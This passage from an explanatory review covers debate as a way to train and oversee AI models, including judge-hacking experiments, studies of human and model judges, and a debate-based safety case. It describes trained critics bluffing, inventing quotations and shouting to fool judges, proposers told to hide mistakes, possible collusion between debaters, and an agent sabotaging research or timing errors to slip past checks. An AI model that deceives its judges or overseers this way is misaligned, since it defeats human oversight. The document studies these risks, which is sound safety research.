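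The critic also attacked correct solutions. On a logarithm problem, it claimed that the proposer had not shown that its two answers were the only ones. The judge redid the calculation and rejected the objection. Wells and colleagues' critic had won with similar complaints about incomplete proofs, but their main judge was a much smaller model. The Flash Lite judge had also been warned that the critic looks for flaws even in correct solutions.

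The researchers tried two sets of instructions for the critic. One told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and the other told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both. Early in training it often conceded, but conceding earned it little because its reward depended on making the proposer lose, and by the end it rarely did so.

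### Tricks that work on every problem

When the reward came from the true answers, the model's reward on the training problems rose well above its reward on the test problems. With a judge, the gap was much smaller. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the training problems, learning and hacking both happened faster, and the gap for true answers widened much more than the gap for the judge's verdicts.

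Kenton and colleagues suggest a worrying explanation for this result, which otherwise seems to favor training with a judge. The skill needed for a geometry problem may not help with a probability problem, but a phrase that fools the judge can work on both. Learning to convince the judge would then carry over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. If so, developers can't ignore judge hacking even if it succeeds on only a small share of the training problems, since the model could learn the trick there and use it everywhere.

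### What a rebuttal added when the judge was weaker

The Flash Lite judge could solve many of the problems itself, so it may not have depended much on the debate. To make it depend on the debate more, the researchers switched off its reasoning mode and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. They then repeated the experiment with the judge alone, with a critic, and with a critic and a rebuttal.

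The judge alone was the easiest to hack. Adding a critic slowed the fall in MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. Accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced answers nearly as accurate as those from ordinary debate with the standard judge. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal had made no difference, probably because that judge already resisted hacking well.

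This is better evidence for the value of replies than Arnesen and colleagues found in their reading experiment, where the judge could decide by comparing quotations. Here the judge had a solution and a criticism of it, and was poorly equipped to check either. In one debate, the critic vaguely suggested that the calculus in a correct solution needed a closer look. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained what it showed, and the judge accepted the solution.

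The arguments were often bad. Without a rebuttal, the critic mainly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, which easily swayed the weakened judge. When the proposer could rebut, it responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Software could have caught the invented quotations, as it did in the reading experiments, because the full solution was available for comparison.

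### Players with instructions to mislead

The researchers also tested whether training would correct a model that started out trying to deceive. They told the proposer to solve each problem privately, then write a visible solution that hid a subtle mistake leading to a wrong answer. In some runs, they told the critic to argue for whichever verdict was false.

At first the proposer mostly obeyed the instruction to give a wrong answer, but clumsily. It jumped to answers that did not follow from its work, and once wrote that it "was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems normally. In each version of the experiment, its accuracy recovered to about the same peak as without the instruction. The researchers suggest that it is easier to win with a correct solution than with a well-hidden mistake.

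The proposer also recovered when it trained against the judge alone, so an opponent wasn't necessary. As before, accuracy peaked higher with debate, and the judge was harder to hack. With the weakened judge, the critic instructed to mislead kept reporting errors that didn't exist throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them. This lowered the judge's MCC, but the proposer improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

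Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. The instruction to give wrong answers lowered the model's reward on almost every problem, so training had many opportunities to remove the behaviour. A model with a hidden aim might answer correctly during training and behave differently later, which the reward would never discourage.

In such a case the two players might also cooperate. A critic that shared the proposer's aim could deliberately overlook the proposer's mistakes, and the judge would learn nothing from the debate. In their post, the researchers say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. They plan to start with models that don't yet collude and to train them in a way that gives them no reason to.

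### Simpler remedies that did not help

Debate is complicated, so the researchers also tried to make training with a single player more robust. In one version, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one. They hoped a correct solution would make the flaws in a wrong one easier to see, but the model hacked the judge faster, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. This was a preliminary experiment without separate test problems, but Liu and colleagues had also found that comparing outputs in pairs didn't prevent hacking.

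In another version, the model had to divide its solution into short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than before. The researchers suspect that the model focused too much on the format and not enough on the mathematics.

Google DeepMind also tried debates that could end in a draw and debates with a critic that did not learn. Both did about as well as the judge alone, or worse. The researchers conclude from this that the critic has to train together with the proposer. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from optimising the critic, but its proposer had no chance to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses. The evidence from Google DeepMind is thin, because the paper covers these runs in one sentence, with no figures and no information on how capable the fixed critics were.

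### Why an honest critic learned slowly

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in debate training. To find out whether it could do better, the researchers kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. They did this in two ways:

- The critic gave its own verdict on each solution and earned a reward when the verdict was right. It learned to do this reasonably well.
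- The critic earned a reward when it led the Flash Lite judge to the right verdict, which meant defending correct solutions and attacking wrong ones. It improved, but only slowly.

The first result shows that the model could learn to recognise many wrong solutions. Its difficulty was convincing the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the model to learn from, or the judge may have stuck to its first impression. Kenton and colleagues have not yet worked out which.

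The rules for judging may have made this harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, and faulty reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer. Even if a critic proves that one step is wrong, the judge may have to solve the problem again to check the answer, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, the judge only has to settle one small point at the end of the argument. A rule that rejected any solution with a serious error would be closer to that proposal, although it would also reject some correct answers.

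### What happened without a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favor the player that wrote more, and accuracy then collapsed. The researchers expect that debate training with current models and protocols will lead to judge hacking unless the developer restricts the players.

The critic has an advantage even before it learns any tricks. It sees the finished solution and can choose the objection most likely to work, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection. Kenton and colleagues see some benefit in this, because it forces the proposer to write overwhelmingly convincing solutions. But it also means a small weakness in the judge can let the critic win every time.

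With limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, the game stayed balanced enough for the proposer to maintain its accuracy. The critic still used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject solutions because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". At the 150-word limit, it was more aggressive than at the lower limits and occasionally dominated the game.

A word limit also keeps out good arguments. The mistake in the minimisation problem took fewer than 100 words to explain, but a subtle error in a long proof might take a page. A critic that has found the error but can't explain it within the limit may do better with a short, confident bluff. The limit doesn't prevent short bluffs, such as the invented quotations that fooled the weakened judge.

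Choosing the limit may be difficult on tasks without an answer key. A developer would notice if the critic won nearly every debate, since measuring win rates doesn't require the true answers. A critic that won somewhat too often would be much harder to notice, because many bad solutions could produce the same win rate. Kenton and colleagues could confirm that their limits worked because they had the true answers. Their method lets a developer decide when to stop training without an answer key, but the developer might still need one to set up the game. One could choose the limit on mathematics problems and then use it elsewhere, but nobody has tested whether a good limit for one task is also good for another.

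### Costs and open questions

Debate training takes more steps to reach its peak than training with the judge alone, and the steps that train the critic don't train solutions. Because one model plays both roles, learning one may interfere with the other. Using two separate models would avoid this but would double the memory needed. The software is also more complicated, and training is harder to keep stable.

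The researchers don't know why accuracy levelled off about two and a half points below the run with true answers. The critic may have stopped finding new mistakes, or the judge may have been too unreliable to reward further improvement. They also can't fully explain why debate kept the judge reliable. They guess that this reliability led to the higher peak, because a proposer that can't easily fool the judge has to keep learning mathematics for longer.

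Other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly because the problems and the reinforcement learning algorithm are proprietary. The judge is publicly available and the paper includes the prompts, so they could try something similar with other models. That would be worthwhile because the results seem to depend a lot on the details. Wells and colleagues' judge got worse in a similar experiment, but the two studies differed in the models, problem difficulty, length of private reasoning and rules for critiques, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered most.

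Competition mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for a judge. Each problem has one correct answer, and a careful judge can often check a disputed step by calculation. A judge can't do that when deciding whether an essay is well written or a research plan is promising, so confident language may have more influence. The judge and the debaters in this study also came from the same family of models, so they may have had more in common than a person would have with a far more capable AI.

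Kenton and colleagues plan to move on to such tasks. These have no answer key, so the researchers suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, to measure whether the answers improve. This would be cheaper than asking people, but it assumes that the more powerful model can't be fooled in the same way. That assumption may not hold, because in Liu and colleagues' experiment the refusals that fooled one judge also fooled a second.

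## Which judges gain from hearing the arguments

Debate training needs a judge that is better at telling right answers from wrong ones after hearing the arguments. If they make no difference, the reward is no better than if the judge had seen the answer alone, and the compute used to generate the arguments is wasted. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested which judges benefit. None trained its debaters to debate, so the results describe the reward at the start of training, before a model has learned what fools its judge.

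### Five pairings on code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues paired stronger models with weaker judges from the same companies. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposer's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and explained why.

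The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for correct solutions and one for wrong ones. For each class,

F1 = 2 × (solutions the judge rightly puts in the class) / (solutions the judge puts in the class + solutions that belong there).

In this invented example, 75 of 100 solutions are correct:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 72 of 75 | 72 of 75 |
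| Wrong solutions accepted | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| F1 for correct solutions | 2 × 72 / (87 + 75) = 0.89 | 2 × 72 / (80 + 75) = 0.93 |
| F1 for wrong solutions | 2 × 10 / (13 + 25) = 0.53 | 2 × 17 / (20 + 25) = 0.76 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 89% |

Macro-F1 rises by 13 points and accuracy by only 7, because wrong solutions are a quarter of the total but count for half of the macro-F1 score. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong solution the worse mistake in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

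These are their results:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Wrong solutions accepted, as a share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% |
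| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge did not reject more correct solutions. For the first pairing, the figures imply that the judge accepted about 95% of correct solutions in both formats, while its acceptance of wrong ones fell from about 61% to 33% with debate. The proposer would learn from the gap between these two rates, which grew from about 35 points to 62.

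Plain error rates were also lower with debate than with consultancy, falling from 19.5% to 12.1% for the larger Qwen pairing, from 19.2% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 30.3% to 19.3% for Opus. This suggests that the gain is not just a product of using macro-F1, which penalises a judge that accepts nearly everything, as judges in consultancy tend to do. The extra text in a debate was not enough to explain the gain on code either. When the researchers used two independent consultants instead of one, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one got worse.

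### Critics worth listening to, and judges that check

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be able to tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was less than one point better. In both cases the judge also checked less of the argument when a critic took part. Another model, Claude Opus, read samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done its own working. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of the consultancy samples but only 31% of the debate samples, and the smaller Qwen judge in 67% and 53%. The judges that gained from debate did their own working at least 88% of the time in both formats. No person checked these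 labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for a few mislabelled transcripts to explain.

One programming problem asks for a tree in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's program set the lower limit for this total at *n*, the number of nodes, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. When the larger Qwen judge saw only the solution, it retraced the examples in the problem and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct limit, the judge worked through a new case, a tree with three nodes and a requested total of 3. It found that the total could not be less than 5, and rejected the program.

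The gpt-oss judge had a similar opportunity on another problem. The critic correctly said that the program gave the wrong answer for an input of 0. The judge replied that the program treated 0 as a special case and printed the right answer. The program contained no such special case, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. In a further test that supports the first condition, the researchers kept the larger Qwen model's debates and changed only the judge or the judge's instructions.

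| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 points (not significant) |

A stronger judge or simpler instructions raised scores in consultancy but barely changed them in debate. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test, which sometimes led the smaller judge to report nonexistent bugs in correct programs. Part of the 14-point gain therefore came from instructions that lowered consultancy scores. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They did not repeat the puzzles with simpler instructions, so the gains there could also be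 too high.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, on a set of Python tasks called BigCodeBench, judges did worse with debate. They accepted 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers attribute this to flaws in the benchmark. An automated review found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions or tests that no valid program could pass. When the tests are faulty, a judge who correctly accepts a valid program is marked wrong.

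### Is this still debate?

One objection is that a critic who may agree with the proposer helps the judge grade, so the setup doesn't test whether the judge can cope with someone trying to win. This matters because the successful judges' macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's own, so they were mostly adopting its opinion. That works while the critic is honest, but if it attacked correct solutions too, as the trained critics of 2026 did, these judges would reject nearly everything.

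Elasky and colleagues chose this format to find out what an independent critic adds to open consultancy. They accept that their game is not adversarial and want to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial games. Their results so far cover only labelling, and they say that better labels do not guarantee a better trained model.

Five pairings are also a small basis for a rule about when debate works. Elasky and colleagues call their rule a hypothesis and acknowledge that they cannot fully separate its two conditions from general differences in ability. They later added three pairings on mathematics, and debate beat consultancy on two of them, including the gpt-oss pairing that had failed on code. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well on mathematics when it saw only the solution, so debate beat consultancy there only by avoiding the harm that one-sided argument did.

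### People and models hearing the same debater

Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges on questions about science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each question offered a true statement and a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each defending one statement over three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges, and the questions were hard only because most people know little about the subjects. Judges answered before the debate and again after it.

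The study had 507 human participants in five experiments, so each result comes from a smaller group. Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched away from it. Among the 80 participants in consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, though their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

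How people switched their answers is good evidence that debate helped them correct themselves. The comparison with consultancy is weaker evidence, because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The debate group's final accuracy is also modest for questions with two options, since random guessing would get at least 53 of 92 right about 9% of the time.

The model judges started much higher:

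| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes (p = 0.044) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes (p < 0.01) |

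Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after hearing a single adviser (consultancy), from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate was not clearly better or worse for it than consultancy.

The three small open models at the bottom of the table date from 2024 and early 2025, and much of their decline came from the order of the speeches. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A developer could show such a judge each debate in both orders and average the verdicts, so that a model would gain nothing from speaking first. But when the order affects a judge's verdicts this much, the content of the speeches has little effect on them.

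The stronger models probably knew most of the answers already, so debate could add little. The researchers therefore told half of the model judges to believe something false about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed, and the other half to believe the truth. This lowered accuracy before the debate to about 50%. Debate then raised it significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%), but not for the other three large models. Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given. These results are hard to interpret, since a model that keeps a false belief may only be following its instructions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that telling judges to hold a view and also to revise it for good reasons may have seemed contradictory.

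### Panels and votes

A panel can cancel out mistakes that its members make independently. Carro and colleagues grouped 216 of their human judges into 72 panels of three, putting together judges who had read the same debate, and counted the votes each panel would have cast.

| How the group decides | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

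Both gains are statistically significant. As individuals, the same people gained about 13 points, so voting added roughly six more. Discussion did not improve accuracy in an experiment where 127 people read a debate and then talked it over in small groups. Accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, although the participants became more confident.

Panels of models gained less. A majority vote among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each told what to believe, was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it, which is not a significant change. Seven copies did not do significantly better than three. Making the copies reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly in panels where most copies had started with the true belief.

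Discussion did help when the judges differed. In panels of seven drawn from five models, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges also had different personas, so the gain could have come from either the models or the personas. The researchers did not test voting in mixed panels. The result fits the theoretical case for diverse juries. The eight votes in Google DeepMind's debate training all came from one judge, so they lack the benefit of diversity.

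### Judges who already have an opinion

The people in that study knew little about the topics, but Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with firmer views for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, and half were sceptical of those beliefs. They judged factual claims about the disease that the researchers could check against scientific articles. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played the debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources that the judges did not have.

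| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both judges with mainstream beliefs and sceptics by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy was significant for the mainstream group but not for sceptics, who also improved after hearing a consultant. Consultancy did most harm when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, with no opponent to defend the right answer as there would be in a debate. In the 140 sessions where this happened, judges kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

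Rahman and colleagues collected 448 debate sessions, compared with 92 in the other study, but each participant judged several claims. The two experiments have different weaknesses, and both suggest that debate helps people, which makes that conclusion more believable.

Their findings on model judges are more favourable to debate than those of Carro and colleagues. Every kind of model judge did better with debate than with consultancy. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave it a human participant's background and beliefs, which the debaters also knew. As in Khan and colleagues' study, though, debate's lead may partly reflect how readily model judges agree with a single consultant. Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time with debate, 19 points more than with a consultant, where it did barely better than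 chance.

### What human judges would cost

The gains are clearer for human judges, but the reinforcement learning runs of 2026 used model judges, partly because human judging takes more time and money. A session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes. Wells and colleagues' self-play training held 512 debates per step, so 100 steps needed 51,200 verdicts. At 11 minutes each, people would need about 9,400 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. Elasky and colleagues estimate that a debate between their larger Qwen models costs about six cents, including the verdict.

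Human judges may have gained from debate because they lacked knowledge, not because they were human. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and their human judges knew far less about the topics than the models did. Elasky and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Debate helped on the ARC puzzles, of which Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% by itself and Opus 4.5 only 28.8%. A model judge may therefore gain as much as a person when a task is too hard for it to solve alone, provided it can still follow and check a specific objection. Developers would need debate for the same kind of task.

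A developer could test for this before training by measuring whether the critic recognises wrong solutions better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues recommend such an audit. But training changes the critic's honesty, so the result would soon be out of date. The developer would have to repeat the audit on debates from later in the run, using problems with known answers.

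## A safety argument that rests on debate training

A developer can audit the critic and the judge to find out whether a debate format is worth training on. Before using the trained model for important work, the developer also needs reason to think the model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. To build a safety case, the developer divides one overall claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reviewer can check, such as a test result or a proof.

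Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined a safety case for a model trained by debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In earlier outlines, the argument was that a model was unable to do serious harm, or that safeguards would stop it. Buhl and colleagues assume that the model could do serious harm and try to show that it won't. Much of the evidence the case needs doesn't exist yet, and they wrote the sketch partly to find out what is missing.

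### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

In the example, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research. One copy answers the developers' questions but can't run code. The sketch mainly concerns a second copy, an agent that works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The developers send it a question, and it can use the datacentre freely for about 12 hours, doing work that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

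Buhl and colleagues make four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers no more than a small fraction of the time, ε′.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm.

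Each claim depends on the one before. Knowing how debaters behave at equilibrium doesn't help if training never reaches it. The error rate must be low before deployment if it is to stay low, and without a limit on errors in deployment, the developer can't calculate how much harm those errors could do. If a developer were 90% sure of each claim, assuming the earlier ones held, it would be only about 66% sure of all four.

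Honesty here means giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts as an error too.

### Why winning does not show that training has converged

To show that training has converged, Buhl and colleagues would check that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable. These checks are evidence of a local equilibrium, where neither debater gains from a small change to its weights, but the claim requires a global equilibrium, where no change of any size would help either debater much.

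A high win rate in self-play can't show this. A model debating a copy of itself wins half the time on average, regardless of its skill. When the two roles differ, a proposer may have a high win rate only because its critic is weak.

Suppose a critic bluffs and wins 25% of its debates. If it spent half its words checking the solution, it would bluff less convincingly and rarely find the mistake, so it would win only 20%. If it spent all its words checking, it would win 60%. Training changes the critic in small steps, and small steps toward checking lower its win rate, so it keeps bluffing. Both players stop improving with the proposer winning 75% of debates, although the critic could gain 35 percentage points by switching entirely to checking.

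Arnesen and colleagues' debater beat earlier versions of itself, which shows progress but doesn't rule out a better strategy. A more direct test is to freeze one player and keep training the other against it. If the frozen player's reward falls, its opponent has found a better strategy, so the two were not at equilibrium. A level reward is weaker evidence that they were, because the opponent may also have got stuck. Kenton and colleagues ran a milder check by matching players from different stages of training, which tested only strategies that the run had already found.

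The required precision is another problem. In the earlier example for prover-estimator debate, guaranteeing 90% correct answers required that neither side could gain more than about five millionths of a point. Measuring an average that precisely would take about ten billion debates, even if every debate ended in a win or a loss.

Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence, from much simpler games in which every strategy fits in a table, that ordinary training can find a global equilibrium in a realistic time. The argument also depends on the model exploring fully during training, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

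### Whether the best strategy is to be right

Without an answer key, the claim that good play implies honesty is hard to test directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the debate with an imaginary procedure, M, in which people judge every possible line of argument. If the debaters split each claim into three parts for ten rounds, there are 59,049 possible final questions. A judge would answer all of them under M but only one in a debate.

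The developer then has to show two things. The first is that debaters at equilibrium give the same answers as M, or as a slightly altered version of it. This requires a proof, which Buhl and colleagues hope to get from prover-estimator debate, a method meant to keep debaters from benefiting from obfuscated arguments.

The other is that M is nearly always right, which depends partly on how reliable people are, because the judge in a large system would be a model that imitates human verdicts. A developer would have to measure how often people make systematic mistakes and how closely the model matches their verdicts. Trial debates on mathematics could provide some of this evidence, but people may make different mistakes on questions without known answers. Buhl and colleagues also don't know how much systematic error the argument can tolerate. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts.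 Carro and colleagues later found that most human judges sided with a debater who exploited a cognitive bias, which supports that expectation.

Debate might fail even with perfect judges. A debater could use a word in two senses, arguing in one place that a training method "works" because it raises test scores, and in another that any method that "works" is safe to use. A judge who sees only one of these claims won't notice the switch. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Some true conclusions are also hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense that an experiment isn't worth running.

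Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank, so they have not shown that M's answers would survive small changes in the subclaims' probabilities. They say that unstable answers would make prover-estimator debate less useful but not less safe.

### Training that continues in deployment

A model may behave differently when it meets new kinds of work or can tell that training is over. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose never ending training. The developer uses debate to evaluate everything the model does and updates it after every *k* actions. The developer would have to show that these updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model, and could also mix in questions with known answers to track the error rate over time. Buhl and colleagues have not settled what counts as one action, which could be a single command or a whole experiment.

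They express the benefit as a limit on how much worse the system does than an aligned one. If *L* is the most that a single decision can cost and *T* is the number of decisions, the total loss is at most roughly

*L* × *k* × √*T* + *L* × ε′ × *T*,

up to a constant factor. With 100 times as many decisions, the first part grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold. Over a long deployment, most of the possible loss therefore comes from the errors that debate training failed to remove, and more frequent updates do little about those.

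Training the model indefinitely also gives it unlimited time to learn the judge's weaknesses. The lasting plateau in Google DeepMind's experiment is encouraging, but those training runs used one kind of mathematics problem, and an agent doing research would keep encountering new kinds of problems.

### How many errors the use can tolerate

For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the model makes every remaining error to cause harm. They then ask how many bad actions sabotage would require, and whether the agent could take that many before the datacentre is reset. Experts would have to estimate the required number by working through possible attacks. That estimate could go out of date, because continued training may make the agent capable of doing the same damage in fewer actions.

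Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. The agent makes one error per run on average. If errors happen at random, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent that could choose when to make errors might make ten in one run and none in the next nine, which would keep the average at one per run while a tenth of the runs could contain sabotage. UK AISI acknowledges this worst case in its research agenda.

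As an extra check, a version of the model trained to assess papers debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate, it has a 0.03% chance of passing five, provided the debates are independent. If the judge always misses that kind of flaw, five debates are no better than one. The check also rejects some correct papers, since one with a 90% chance of passing each debate would pass all five only 59% of the time.

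Error rates in existing results are far higher than those in this example. At its best, Kenton and colleagues' debate-trained model still got about a quarter of its test problems wrong. Many of those were probably sincere mistakes on hard problems, but no one can distinguish them from deliberate ones by the error rate alone.

### How AISI divides up the missing work

AISI's agenda, which appeared at the same time as the sketch in May 2025, turns these gaps into separate problems for theorists and experimenters.

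| Gap | Theoretical work | Experimental work |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Find ways to turn unstable arguments into stable ones | Make small changes to outputs and see whether the conclusions change |
| Systematic human error | Design debates that avoid questions people reliably get wrong | Compare ways of having people judge subclaims |
| Obfuscated arguments | Reduce how accurately the prover must estimate probabilities | Build a dataset to see whether such arguments appear in practice |
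| Honesty | Define honesty separately from correctness | Test whether debate works with people and current models |

The agenda also proposes a harder test than Google DeepMind's, which only prompted players to mislead. One team would train misaligned goals into a model, and another would apply debate training without knowing what the first team had done. The researchers would then measure how much of the bad behaviour remained. UK AISI also funds outside researchers, and its *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* lists tests of scalable oversight among the work AISI wants.

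One reader of the agenda commented that they didn't expect debate to work but thought many of the problems were worth solving anyway. They doubted that anyone could neatly define systematic human error. The team replied that it would assume only that people are wrong on a small, unknown share of questions. A debate protocol would then report uncertainty whenever those errors could reverse the answer.

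### OpenAI's rules for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI describes as a long-term goal because AI is harder to analyse rigorously than aviation or nuclear power. 卜 reported for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, that someone outside the training team would look for flaws in each case and write a dissent. Each senior leader reviewing the case could veto the run.

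OpenAI's guidelines deal with whether a training run is safe to continue. They don't cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Buhl and colleagues instead ask whether the finished model is safe to use. Their argument couldn't justify starting a run, because the evidence of equilibrium appears only near the end of it. Until then, the developer has to rely on other measures, such as isolating and monitoring the model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it now uses safety cases but relies heavily on isolation during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

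According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the safety organisation Apollo Research will assess OpenAI's claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI's claim resembles Buhl and colleagues' claim that the debate game rewards correct answers. Apollo will look for evidence in training data and saved copies of the models, while Buhl and colleagues want a proof about the game as well as tests of the judge.

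### The case for and against relying on debate

The best reason to pursue a debate-based case is that it could apply to work nobody can check. Tests on current models may reveal little about much more capable ones, but a theorem about the debate game would still hold if its assumptions did. The developer would also need only to limit how often the model is wrong, not work out the model's goals. Buhl and colleagues would combine the argument with other evidence, such as tests designed to elicit misbehavior and studies of the model's internal workings. Several imperfect arguments can together make a reasonable case if they are likely to fail for different reasons.

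The theory and the successful training runs concern different games. Prover-estimator debate has a proven guarantee, but when Guan and Hou trained models on it, neither player clearly learned its role. Kenton and colleagues' models did learn, but in a simpler game that has no comparable guarantee. A developer therefore can't base a safety argument on the guarantee for one game combined with the training results from the other.

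Correct answers can also do harm. A paper might contain only true statements and still steer researchers towards a bad method. Debating each action may also fail to catch a series of small choices that each look harmless. AISI is studying ways to stop a model from exploiting its freedom to choose among equally good solutions.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly, arguing that researchers tend to justify a system after building it. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues, whose argument begins with the design of training and continues through deployment.

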